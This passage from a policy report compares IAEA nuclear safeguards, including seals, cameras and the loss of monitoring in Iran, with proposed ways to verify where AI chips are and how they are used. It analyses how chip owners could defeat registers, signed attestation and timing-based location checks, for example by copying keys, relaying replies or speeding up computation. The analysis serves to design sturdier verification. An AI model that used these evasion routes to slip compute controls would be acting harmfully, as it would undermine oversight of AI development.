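The rule for welding could also apply to shredding at the scrapyard. The owner would list the chips, the scrapyard would switch on the ones that still work, and the shredder would start only after the chips' signed replies matched the list. If 940 chips reply and 60 are dead, an inspector would have to examine only the 60 by hand.

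### Proposals for a chip register

Many proposals for chip registers include transfers, but they would check the reports in different ways. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that owners or data centre operators register their chips and locations with a central regulator, and that the register be updated with the new owner and location after every sale. It rates this as highly feasible within a year. It also suggests registering data centres that use more than one megawatt, roughly enough for 1,000 H100s, so the consignment in the example would be close to the limit.

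One update per sale is simpler than two reports, but if only the seller files it, there is no second report to check it against. The rating seems plausible for setting up a database. Getting the entries to agree could take much longer, given that the IAEA's software still failed to match three-quarters of foreign transfers more than forty years after the rules came in.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would start the record at manufacture and include each chip's declared purpose. Certified auditors would visit large sites, and software would raise an alert if, for example, a chip registered to one laboratory reported from another region. The paper warns that without routine checks such a system could become merely symbolic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) directly compares nuclear material accountancy with a register that follows chips from fabrication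 to destruction. It considers such a register feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen facilities made advanced chips in 2023. The first entry in each chip's history would therefore come from a small group of companies.

Chips already in use are harder to register, because nobody reported their earlier transfers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server makers, and using them to check what owners report. This is a form of transit matching after the fact, and it would work less well for chips transferred privately since their first sale.

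Other proposals add readings from the chips. The non-profit Future of Life Institute (2024) recommended that the US export control agency, BIS, set up a register and gradually introduce on-chip checks of location and use as a second source of evidence. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) combines mandatory reports of possession, transfer and decommissioning with location checks based on signal delay. Authorities would be alerted if many chips stopped responding at once. Advance notice of transfers would make the alert much more useful, because the verifier could first exclude chips that were due to be in transit.

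In the United States, chip policy researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist recommended a narrower measure. They wanted BIS to consider requiring notifications about the location and ownership of export-controlled chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025).

American export licences already require some of this information. In January 2026, the government opened a route for selling certain advanced chips to China. Licence holders using it must document downstream users and restrict resale and re-export, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Applicants must also identify their customers' end users in China and several other countries, including addresses, ownership and any intermediaries, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).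 These filings resemble the exporter's advance notice in the nuclear system. A regulator could match them only if the buyer also reported which chips arrived.

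## Seals, cameras and knowledge between inspections

An operator can open a container of plutonium after an inspector has measured it. To keep relying on that measurement, the IAEA needs continuity of knowledge, an unbroken basis for believing that what inspectors verified is still there and unchanged.

Suppose an inspector measures 2 kg of plutonium in a can and seals the lid. If the seal is intact a year later, the can still holds what it held when it was measured. The seal doesn't correct errors in the measurement, so if the instrument read 5% too high, the figure is still 5% too high. If the inspector had sealed the can without measuring it, an intact seal would show only that the same unknown contents were still inside. The IAEA sometimes does this on purpose, and its glossary describes "freezing" unverified material until someone can measure it.

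Seals save inspectors from repeating many measurements. In the earlier example of a store of highly enriched uranium, the inspector had to measure 57 of the 500 drums. Repeating that every month, to meet the timeliness goal, would take 684 measurements a year. If the inspector seals the store after the first round, later visits are mostly spent checking the seals.

### What a seal has to be part of

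A passive seal has no electronics. The inspector threads a metal wire or fibre-optic cable through the lid and body of a container and joins the ends in a single-use seal. Each seal has a unique number and pattern of markings, so that an operator can't break it and fit a duplicate. Inspectors check some types on site with an electronic reader and take others back to headquarters.

An active seal contains a battery and a circuit that constantly monitors the loop and logs each opening and closing. Inspectors can reuse it and, at some sites, read it remotely. A passive seal can show that someone opened a container during the year, but an active seal's log might show that it was open for 26 minutes on 4 March. The inspector can compare that with the operator's account of the day.

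Neither type is useful unless the container and the attachment are also secure. The glossary defines a sealing system as the container, the means of attaching the seal, and the seal itself, and inspectors have to examine all three. A thief who can unscrew the back of a cabinet can get inside without breaking the seal on the front door. A wire with too much slack may let someone lift the lid far enough to reach inside. The underside of a heavy storage cask matters too, but lifting the cask to check it is difficult, so inspectors may instead seal it to something immovable. An intact seal then shows that nobody has moved the cask to get at its base.

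Cameras cover places where the operator has to keep working. A seal won't work on a cooling pond that staff use every week, but a camera above it can record each cask that comes and goes. If the camera takes a picture every ten minutes and removing a cask takes an hour, the removal will appear in about six pictures. Inspectors or their software then compare the pictures with the movements the operator declared.

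Unattended monitors take measurements while inspectors are away. They are most useful at reactors that refuel while running, because these have no yearly shutdown when an inspector could count all the fuel. Radiation detectors near the core register each bundle of fuel going in or out, and others count the used bundles on their way to storage. Detectors at a doorway can pick up radioactive material passing through.

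Where the state agrees, these devices send their data to the IAEA over a network, along with regular reports on their own condition. The agency can then learn of a dead battery within days, instead of finding at the next inspection that a camera had recorded nothing for months. The devices also keep a copy of their data, so a network failure need not leave a gap in the agency's knowledge if the device keeps running and an inspector can eventually collect the recordings. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved routine remote transmission at the power reactors in the United Arab Emirates, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

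The agency checked about 24,000 seals in 2025, or about 66 a day. It had just under 1,400 cameras in service, an average of roughly one for each facility or other location it verifies. But the design for the Rokkasho plant alone called for about 70 cameras, so many sites must have none.

Devices fail, and people break seals for innocent reasons, such as reaching a leaking pipe in an emergency. The IAEA treats a broken seal as an anomaly, its term for something that might result from diversion or prevents the agency from drawing a conclusion. The operator must report the break by the fastest means available. Under the agency's rule, the break does not necessarily mean that anyone removed material, and inspectors measure the material again to find out.

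Measuring again is easy for a can on a shelf and very hard for used fuel inside a welded cask. Where it is hard, the IAEA normally uses two devices, so that it can rely on one if the other fails. It approved such a system for a dry store in Brazil in the same year. If each device had an independent 2% chance of failing during a year, the chance of losing both would be 0.04%. But the failures would not be independent if a single power cut could stop both devices, so it helps to combine devices that work in different ways.

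### Iran, 2021 to 2026

Iran lost the IAEA's confidence in stages. In 2015 it agreed with six governments to limit its nuclear programme and accept monitoring well beyond its ordinary safeguards agreement. The extra monitoring covered the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to drop its commitments a year later and stopped observing them altogether on 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors could no longer visit the centrifuge workshops.

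Much of the agency's equipment stayed in place, but inspectors needed access to it. Grossi told the board in 2021 that the agency's confidence in its continuity of knowledge "had been declining over time" and had recently fallen much further, according to the conflict research organisation Crisis Group. In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment installed for the deal. The IAEA lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran had made and now held, and about its stocks of heavy water, which some reactors need, and uranium ore concentrate. The agency says it cannot restore that knowledge.

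Inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants under the ordinary safeguards agreement, so the agency knew how many centrifuges Iran had installed there (over 20,000 by June 2025). It did not know how many others Iran had built.

Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections and had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of the month. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote that the country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer of material out of a safeguarded site. Iran made no such declaration, and on 2 July it enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

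The agency's last estimate of the enriched uranium is for 13 June 2025:

| Enriched uranium | Stock (kg) | Change since the previous report (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% uranium-235 | 2,391.1 | +169.7 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 | +515.6 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 | −90.4 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 | +32.3 |
| Other chemical forms, all levels | 834.4 | 0 |
| Total | 9,874.9 | +627.3 |

The first four rows are uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. At 60% enrichment, the 440.9 kg would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The stock had grown by 32.3 kg in the roughly four weeks since 17 May, the date of the previous report's figures. That increase contained about 19 kg of uranium-235, over three-quarters of a significant quantity.

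Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The other 8 kg is an estimate based on Iran's reports and how the plants had been running. The agency therefore had very good knowledge of this stock on the day that knowledge ended. On 30 July 2025 the agency reminded Iran that the one-month goal for checking highly enriched uranium had already passed.

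The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records that by late February 2026 Iran had let inspectors return at least once to every undamaged facility that held nuclear material. Iran had not admitted them to any facility damaged in the earlier attacks. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the agency stopped inspecting for a second time. Since then, its inspectors appear to have returned only to the Bushehr power station.

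Satellite images have filled little of the gap. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Without access, the agency could not tell whether the vehicles were moving uranium, clearing rubble or delivering cement. Grossi said in March that the agency believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in those tunnels. But in June the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency could not provide any information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts.

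The gap is different for another enrichment plant at Isfahan, because the agency never had knowledge of it to lose. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the attacks began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

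The position had not improved by late 2026. In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency's work had to stay confidential. At the board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

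### What it takes to close a gap

Inspectors can no longer use an earlier measurement once a seal is cut or they lose confidence in the monitoring system. A seal can be cut in seconds, while confidence in a whole system can decline gradually, as it did in Iran during 2021. Reconnecting a camera does not make the old measurement usable again, because the new footage can only show that nothing has left since the camera restarted.

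For the enriched uranium, the IAEA wants Iran to submit a special report on the state of the damaged facilities and the material that was in them, which amounts to a new declaration. It also wants access so that inspectors can verify the report. They would have to find and identify the containers, measure what is inside, and compare the total with the stock of June 2025.

If inspectors found all 440.9 kg, they could be fairly sure that nobody had diverted any of that stock, even without knowing where it had been in the meantime. A shortfall would be much harder to interpret. About 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains one significant quantity, and the agency would have to establish whether a missing 42 kg was under a collapsed tunnel or in another building. It would also have to find out whether Iran had enriched more uranium since the attacks.

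Iran has a reason to withhold the declaration, because disclosing the uranium's location could help an attacker choose targets. The IAEA replies that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran can't make its cooperation conditional on the end of what it sees as threats. This position may be legally correct, but the agency can't measure the uranium until Iran lets it in. The IAEA has also offered to discuss arrangements that take account of Iran's security.

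Measuring again will not work for the centrifuges, because the workshops could keep making new ones during the gap. If Iran declared 5,000 centrifuges in storage and inspectors counted 5,000, they still would not know how many Iran had made since 2021, so there could be others elsewhere. For the uranium, inspectors at least have a verified figure from June 2025 to compare with what they find.

### Three chips and their silences

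A chip that sends signed replies works a little like a remotely monitored seal, and the verifier assumes that nothing changed between replies. That assumption becomes less safe as the gap between replies grows. The schemes compared here are hypothetical, and their replies are assumed to be genuine.

| Chip | Longest gap | What the gap allows | What could cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies every hour | 1 hour, or about 6 if the verifier allows for faults | A short move nearby | Cameras at the exits |
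| Replies every month | About 30 days | A trip abroad, weeks of use there and a return | Seals on the racks, with a record of repairs |
| In a warehouse | The whole time in storage | Removal, use elsewhere or replacement by a dummy | Seals on the crates and a camera on the door |

A chip that reports hourly would miss some replies for ordinary reasons. If 1,000 chips reply 24 times a day and 0.1% of the replies fail, the verifier gets 24 failures a day, mostly from restarts and network faults. It would have to ignore short silences, perhaps anything under six hours, and that limit would then matter more than the reporting interval. Six hours is long enough to drive a chip to an airport but not to use it abroad and bring it back. If the chip never returns, the verifier knows almost exactly when it left and can ask for that day's camera images. Sealing the racks would therefore add little.

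A monthly reply on a fixed date leaves far more time to use chips elsewhere. If a company needs two days to fly 1,000 H100s abroad and two to bring them back, it can use them there for 26 days. In that time, they could do about 22% of the computation in a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and every chip would be back in its rack in time for the next reply.

The verifier could make this much riskier without asking for more replies, by querying each chip on its own random day. If the company takes ten chips away for ten days of a 30-day month, the chance that all ten queries miss that period is (2/3)^10, or 1.7%. If the verifier queried all the chips on a single random day, the company would have a 67% chance of escaping detection. A chip might also keep a signed log of every loss of power, much as an active seal logs each opening. The log would show that the chip was unplugged for two days, but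 not where it went.

Seals on the racks could cover the rest of the month, but they would be harder to use in a data centre than on a reactor vessel, which can stay shut for 12 or 18 months. If 3% of the chips fail each year, technicians would have to replace one of the 1,000 about every 12 days. They would also open racks to change fans, cables and power supplies, and no operator would wait for an inspector each time.

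Active seals, which log each opening, would suit this better. The operator would file a short note for every repair, and the verifier would match the notes to the logged openings. When technicians closed a rack, the verifier could immediately query every chip in it. Checking the contents after someone breaks a seal is the expensive part of the nuclear system, but with working chips it would take seconds.

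Cameras at the doors could record servers leaving the building, though they could not show what was inside a closed crate. Nuclear inspectors can put a radiation detector in the doorway, but an unpowered chip emits nothing that would distinguish it from other electronics.

A chip in a warehouse may send no signed replies for months, but it can be sealed in a crate. Seals work best on things that nobody needs to touch, such as spare chips. A verifier could collect signed replies from the chips during the final factory tests, watch the maker pack the chips and then seal the crates. The buyer would leave the crates shut until someone had checked the seals. This would cover the period between the factory and the data centre, including time in the distributor's warehouse.

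The chips need to be checked before the crate is sealed, because a seal preserves whatever is inside. Sealing a crate of dummy boards, like the replica servers in the Super Micro indictment, would only guarantee that the same dummies arrived. If a consignment reached the warehouse unchecked, the verifier could still seal it, but would have to switch the chips on later to learn what was there.

A gap in a chip's record is in one respect easier to close than a gap in Iran's uranium accounts. When a chip has not responded for three months, a single signed reply can establish that it is the same chip and is back in its declared place. If the rule covers only who holds the chips and where they are now, the verifier may need only that reply and an explanation for the gap.

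A rule about what chips compute is closer to the centrifuge case, because something made during a gap in monitoring can outlast the gap. A company could hide 1,000 chips for 26 days, return them all, and still have the AI model it had partly trained on them. The verifier would have to decide in advance how long a gap it could tolerate, and send someone to the site before that time ran out.

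## When an instrument on the inspected party's premises counts as independent evidence

An IAEA camera above a cooling pond hangs in the operator's building and runs on the operator's electricity, and for most of the year nobody from the agency is there. An AI chip that sends signed replies is even easier for the inspected party to interfere with, because that party owns the chip as well as the building. If the owner can decide what the replies contain, a reply is only another declaration, however good the cryptography. A reply counts as a measurement only if it depends on something the owner can't change without the verifier noticing.

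### What the IAEA requires of its devices

A device must be secure as well as accurate before the agency will use it. According to the IAEA glossary, the agency first validates the equipment by confirming that it meets its design requirements and works safely and securely. It has to validate the whole device even if it has already validated every part, since designers can combine secure parts in an insecure way. The agency then decides whether to authorise the device for its intended use, based partly on a vulnerability assessment, in which agency staff or outside experts formally evaluate the device's security.

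Devices that work unattended must also show whether anyone has interfered with them, which the agency calls tamper indication. The evidence could be physical, such as a damaged housing, or electronic, such as a log entry. An operator can still open a camera, but the evidence lets inspectors know that they can no longer rely on its pictures.

The agency also wants authentication, its term for assurance that data are genuine and come from a particular device. For digital data this depends largely on certified cryptographic methods, so a signed reply from a chip would be familiar to a safeguards inspector. But if an operator held a photograph of a full pond in front of a camera, the resulting image would still pass authentication. Inspectors therefore have to check how the device is installed as well as whether its signatures are valid.

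The strictest rule covers security-critical components, meaning any hardware or software that holds sensitive information that the device's security depends on, such as a secret signing key. If someone compromises such a component, the agency can't authenticate the device's data or use them as independent measurements, even if nobody has found a false reading. If the same rule applied to chips, a verifier who learned that someone had copied a chip's key would have to disregard every later reply signed with it.

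The IAEA sometimes shares an instrument with a plant operator or a national authority. It authorises the equipment for that specific shared use, and a set of documents called a joint use arrangement sets out the procedures and any extra measures needed to keep the agency's conclusions independent. A chip that attests would be an extreme case of joint use, because its owner would run it all day to train AI models and the verifier would use it for only a fraction of a second.

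### From a challenge to a distance

On-chip attestation uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key signs messages, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. In outline, it takes four steps:

1. The maker puts a private key into the chip at the factory and signs a certificate that links the matching public key to that chip.
2. The verifier sends the chip a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
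3. The chip signs the challenge, usually together with a report on its firmware and settings, and sends back the result.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the public key, then checks that the maker signed the certificate.

Because the challenge is a new number each time, an owner can't record a valid reply, ship the chip abroad and play the recording back. A correct signature shows that something with access to the private key signed that number after the verifier sent it. To conclude that the declared chip signed it, the verifier has to assume that the key exists nowhere else.

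Even when a chip signs its report of how much work it has done, the figure is only as reliable as the circuits and software that produced it. NVIDIA's H100 already counts its own operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers these counters weak evidence when an adversary may be involved, because firmware can access them and NVIDIA designed them for debugging.

To learn where the chip is, the verifier times the exchange with its own clock. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Since the signal has to go out and come back:

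maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the verifier's server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. It could still be in Malaysia or Indonesia, so the reply wouldn't confirm a declaration that named a building in Singapore. To place the chip within 10 km, the verifier would need a server that close and a reply within 0.1 milliseconds.

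*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how several such servers, called landmarks, can be used together to narrow down a chip's location. The verifier draws a circle around each landmark, and the chip should be somewhere within the overlap.

An owner can delay a reply, for example by sending the traffic on a detour, but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. A short round trip is therefore good evidence that the chip is near, but a long one isn't evidence that it is far away. A chip in Singapore on a slow connection and a chip in Shenzhen might both reply in 60 milliseconds. A rule based on timing would have to require owners to show that their chips are near a landmark. If a chip fails the test, the verifier has a reason to question the owner but no proof that the chip has moved.

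Satellite positioning is much more precise, but IAPS prefers timing because it would be harder to falsify and is still precise enough to be useful for export controls.

### Four premises

The argument that a signed and timed reply is independent evidence rests on four premises:

1. The private key can't leave the chip, so only the declared chip could have signed.
2. The timing is physical, so the owner can't make a distant chip seem near.
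3. The verifier controls the landmarks and the certificates.
4. The verifier can examine the hardware, so it doesn't have to take anyone's word for how the chip works.

If all these premises hold, the chip's reply is a measurement, even though the inspected party owns the chip. In late 2026, the premise about timing was the best supported, and the one about examining the hardware was the least supported.

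### Whether the key can leave

Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from hardware designed to protect them, often with physical access to the device, and a chip's owner has that access for years. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that the NVIDIA security features used for attestation were never meant to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. If the owner copied the chip's key to another device, left that device in the rack and sent the chip abroad, the device would also pass the timing test, because it would be in the declared building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats protecting this key as the main security problem for remote location checks.

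*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building secure hardware into new chips, with stronger physical defences for the key. According to the paper, this would make location checks much more trustworthy than those based on existing features. It would not help with the millions of chips already in use.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for a lower standard. It distinguishes between companies, well-resourced non-state groups and governments, and concludes that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, as in IAEA verification, rather than absolutely protected. This standard seems reasonable against an ordinary smuggler. If every chip has its own key, a smuggler moving 1,000 chips has to extract 1,000 keys and will probably ruin some of the chips. The standard is less reassuring against a government laboratory, which might find a cheap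 way to extract keys and use it repeatedly. In either case, the verifier would still have to sample the chips that reply and check them for signs of tampering.

Tee and Happel suggest replacing the key with a fingerprint of the chip itself. Their program derives the fingerprint from tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. The chip's many processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. The verifier supplies a random number, the seed, that changes the conditions of the race. Before the chip is sold, the verifier records its fingerprints for many seeds. Later it sends one of these seeds to the chip and compares the fingerprint it gets back with the recorded one.

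Tee and Happel tested the fingerprints on 24 rented H200 chips, with two seeds and ten runs for each. A single new run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better match of two runs was right every time. Guessing would have been right about 4% of the time. But 24 chips is a very small group. At the same single-run error rate of 1.2%, a verifier who checked 100,000 chips would get about 1,200 wrong results in each round. The rate could be higher, because fingerprints are more likely to resemble one another in a larger group. Tee and Happel also say that researchers still need to establish whether the fingerprints survive ageing, transport and changes in temperature, and whether an adversary could simulate them.

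In the test, recording a chip's fingerprint for one seed took eight runs of 2.9 seconds each. A verifier can use each seed only once, so daily checks for five years would require almost 12 hours of recording per chip, and monthly checks would require about 23 minutes.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measured a different fingerprint, based on how long each part of a chip takes to reach memory. The fingerprint barely changed during six hours at full load. It also distinguished perfectly between two chips, but they were different models, and telling one H200 from another is much harder.

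### Whether the timing can be trusted

The 200 km per millisecond figure applies to ordinary fibre. Radio signals in air travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so an owner with a direct radio link could be up to 1,500 km away and still reply within 10 milliseconds. A cautious verifier can use the higher speed, and in the Singapore example mainland China would still be too far away.

The method has a bigger weakness when the verifier tries to estimate a chip's actual distance instead of only its maximum distance. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path, and every router adds delay, so a chip 500 km away might need 10 milliseconds to reply instead of the theoretical five. A verifier can use past data on typical delays to convert 10 milliseconds into an estimate of 500 km. But Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use private fibre and fast connections to shorten the delay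 and make a chip seem to be somewhere else. The estimate would then be wrong, though the maximum distance would still hold. With ordinary pings, which are short, unsigned test messages, an adversary who manipulates delays in both directions can forge a calculated position to within a few tens of kilometres of a chosen place. Signed replies prevent one form of this manipulation, replying early, because nobody can sign a challenge before receiving it.

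The chip also needs time to compute its answer. If the verifier subtracts an allowance for this, an owner who finds a faster way to compute the answer can move the chip up to 100 km farther away undetected for every millisecond saved. Tee and Happel's fingerprint takes 2.9 seconds, so running it just 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. They note that an adversary could overclock the chip or optimise the program. Until someone finds a much faster fingerprint, this method will be better for checking a chip's identity than for measuring its distance.

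Alpay and Alpay measured how well timing locates rented AI chips, without a key or other help from the maker. Few such measurements have been published. For two of the chips, they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices at known locations around the world. For each machine, they checked how well the delays fit the location its provider claimed and 11 decoy locations.

| Rented machine | Measuring points used | Tightest distance limit from one point | Result for the claimed site | Decoys rejected |
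|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Consistent, but only at continental scale | 9 of 11 |
| Server with a V100 chip | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km | 11 of 11 |
| Server with a B200 chip | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km | 11 of 11 |

The errors depended mostly on how close the nearest measuring point was. One B200 probe got an answer in 0.79 milliseconds, which limits the distance to 79 km. In the Sofia test, the nearest useful measuring point was so far away that the researchers couldn't rule out Reykjavik from the delays alone and had to use network registration data.

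These results suggest that a verifier with enough landmarks could usually tell which country a chip is in, except near a border. But the tests were fairly easy. Apart from Sofia itself, the locations in the Sofia test included Sydney, Tokyo and New York, which are simple to rule out. There is no sign that any provider tried to deceive the researchers, and the researchers had no independent proof that the claimed sites were correct.

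The B200 probes also timed replies from a network port on the server, while a separate program measured the chip. A dishonest provider could have put a relay at the claimed site to answer the probes and kept the chip elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay propose preventing this by tying the reply to the chip's fingerprint. If the key was still only in the chip, a signed challenge would also prevent it, because the relay would have to forward the challenge to the distant chip and wait for the signature.

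### Whose landmarks and whose certificates

NVIDIA or the chip's owner controlled most of what a verifier would want to control in the tools available in late 2026. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Customers could choose whether to install it, and the chip would communicate with servers run by NVIDIA. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* quotes the company's description of a "customer-installed software agent" for monitoring the health and inventory of a fleet of chips. An NVIDIA official said the software's accuracy was on a par with other internet-based services, but gave no figure in kilometres. NVIDIA planned to offer the feature first on its Blackwell chips, which have more security features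 for attestation, and was considering it for two older generations.

NVIDIA announced the product, Fleet Intelligence, the same month. It helps an honest company keep track of its chips, but it leaves a gap as a check on dishonest ones, because a smuggler won't install it. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, judged location methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria, according to Tavenner's interview with one of its authors in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Inventory management tools were among those that fell short on security.

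The industry has disputed whether chipmakers could do more. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements in a proposed American law were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster's account is consistent with the tests on rented chips, which located servers without help from the maker. But those tests involved only a handful of machines, and Tech Policy Press published the objection that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale.

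Other companies sell checks too. GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* advertises a service for detecting chip smuggling to companies' export compliance teams. But a verifier can be separate from NVIDIA and still depend on it. Intel's service checks evidence from processors and AI chips together, and its documentation shows that it sends evidence from NVIDIA chips to NVIDIA's own attestation service for verification. If NVIDIA's service made a mistake or were compromised, Intel's customer would also get the wrong answer.

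Certificates create a similar dependence. If the maker certified a second key for a chip, or a thief stole the key the maker uses to sign certificates, another device could pass as the declared one. A verifier could protect itself by recording each chip's public key at the factory and accepting only signatures that match a key on its list. It would then no longer have to ask the maker about every reply, but it would still have to trust that the maker hadn't kept copies of the private keys.

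Landmarks are also instruments on somebody's premises, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that an adversary who takes one over can falsify the travel times directly. Errors can also be accidental. In the B200 test, one of the 169 probes that responded reported a physically impossible delay, probably because its registered location was wrong. The researchers could discard its reading because the other 168 were consistent with one another. With only three landmarks in a region, the verifier might not know which reading to discard. It would be safer for the verifier to own the landmarks, seal them and require tamper indication, as the IAEA does with its unattended devices.

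### Whether anyone can look inside

The IAEA can have experts look for weaknesses in a camera before it authorises the design. A chip verifier would be asking to examine a commercial product with tens of billions of transistors, whose maker has strong reasons to keep the design secret. It could limit the request to the circuits that hold the key and sign the replies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that some researchers recommend open-source designs for a separate security processor for these functions, which would let any government study the plans.

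Published plans show how a chip should work, but to check whether chips follow them, a laboratory would have to take some apart, preferably ones the verifier had picked at random from the production line. The verifier would also need to control updates. Avellar and Grunewald expect makers to add location checks to existing chips through a firmware update, and a later update could change or weaken those checks. A verifier that followed the IAEA's approach would presumably assess each new version before relying on it.

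Governments under inspection also have reasons to want to look inside the instrument. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged security problems in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the regulator's claim that American experts had revealed that the company's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. NVIDIA denied it. A government that believes this claim, whether or not it is true, will not accept evidence from the same chip as independent. An IAEA camera could in theory also be used for spying, but the state knows where it is and can negotiate where it points.

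*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a way to limit what the chip reveals. The chip would measure its own distance from a landmark, without necessarily identifying itself to the landmark, and then report only that it was in an allowed area. This protects the owner's privacy, but the verifier would have to trust the hardware even more, because it would receive only the chip's signed conclusion instead of making its own timing measurement.

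For now, a signed and timed reply from a chip can be independent of the owner without being independent of the maker. That may be enough for a regulator looking for companies that resell chips, because such a company probably can't extract keys in large numbers and the maker isn't under inspection. Nobody has shown that the key is safe from a government with advanced laboratories. If the inspected party is such a government, the reply should probably count as a declaration until someone has physically examined a sample of the chips.

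### Who should run the check

| Who runs it | Landmarks | Keys and certificates | Access to the hardware | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | NVIDIA already has servers for its own service | Issues them | Complete | It would be reporting on its own customers |
| Government of the maker's country | Would have to build them or hire someone | Could require the maker to supply them | Could require it by law | Other governments may suspect spying |
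| International body | Would have to build them in many countries | Would need to record keys at the factory | Only if the maker and its government agree | No such body exists |

A chip maker could start running the checks soonest. Avellar and Grunewald give makers the job of updating the firmware and setting up the landmarks, while BIS, the American export control agency, would periodically ask exporters or owners to start a check. But makers have poor incentives to find and report diversion. A maker that reported a distributor for diverting 5,000 chips could lose a large customer and face awkward questions about how carefully it had checked the buyer, so it could also avoid looking very hard.

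BIS has no sales to protect and could compare the replies with its own licence files. But it has a small budget and outdated technology, according to Avellar and Grunewald, and it would need landmarks in countries that might not welcome them. CSET recommends avoiding conflicts of interest by having a trusted third party, certified by BIS, run the landmarks and the servers that receive the reports. It also wants a single organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several sales. Otherwise a chip's replies could correctly place it in Malaysia while the seller and the buyer each assumed the other had reported the move.

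A third party certified by BIS would be independent of NVIDIA but not of the United States. That is acceptable for American export controls, where the American government is the one relying on the checks. It would not satisfy China under an agreement that limited both countries, just as a Chinese company's assurances about Chinese data centres would not satisfy the United States.

Digital signatures partly solve this problem. Anyone with the public key can check a reply, so American, Chinese and international verifiers could each send their own challenges to the same chip and time the replies from their own landmark servers. None of them would have to trust another's servers, and they could compare results when they disagreed. They would all still depend on whoever made the chip and put the key in it. For most advanced AI chips that is an American company, so China would have particular reason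 to insist on recording the keys at the factory and choosing chips for its own laboratories to take apart.

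## Correct and complete: finding what was never declared

A signed reply, an intact seal and a random sample all test items on a list that the inspected party wrote. They can show that a declaration is correct, meaning that what it states is true, but not that it is complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing that had to be declared. If a state declares 500 drums of uranium and hides another 50 in a barn, an inspector could measure all 500 every day for a year and find no discrepancy without detecting the hidden 50.

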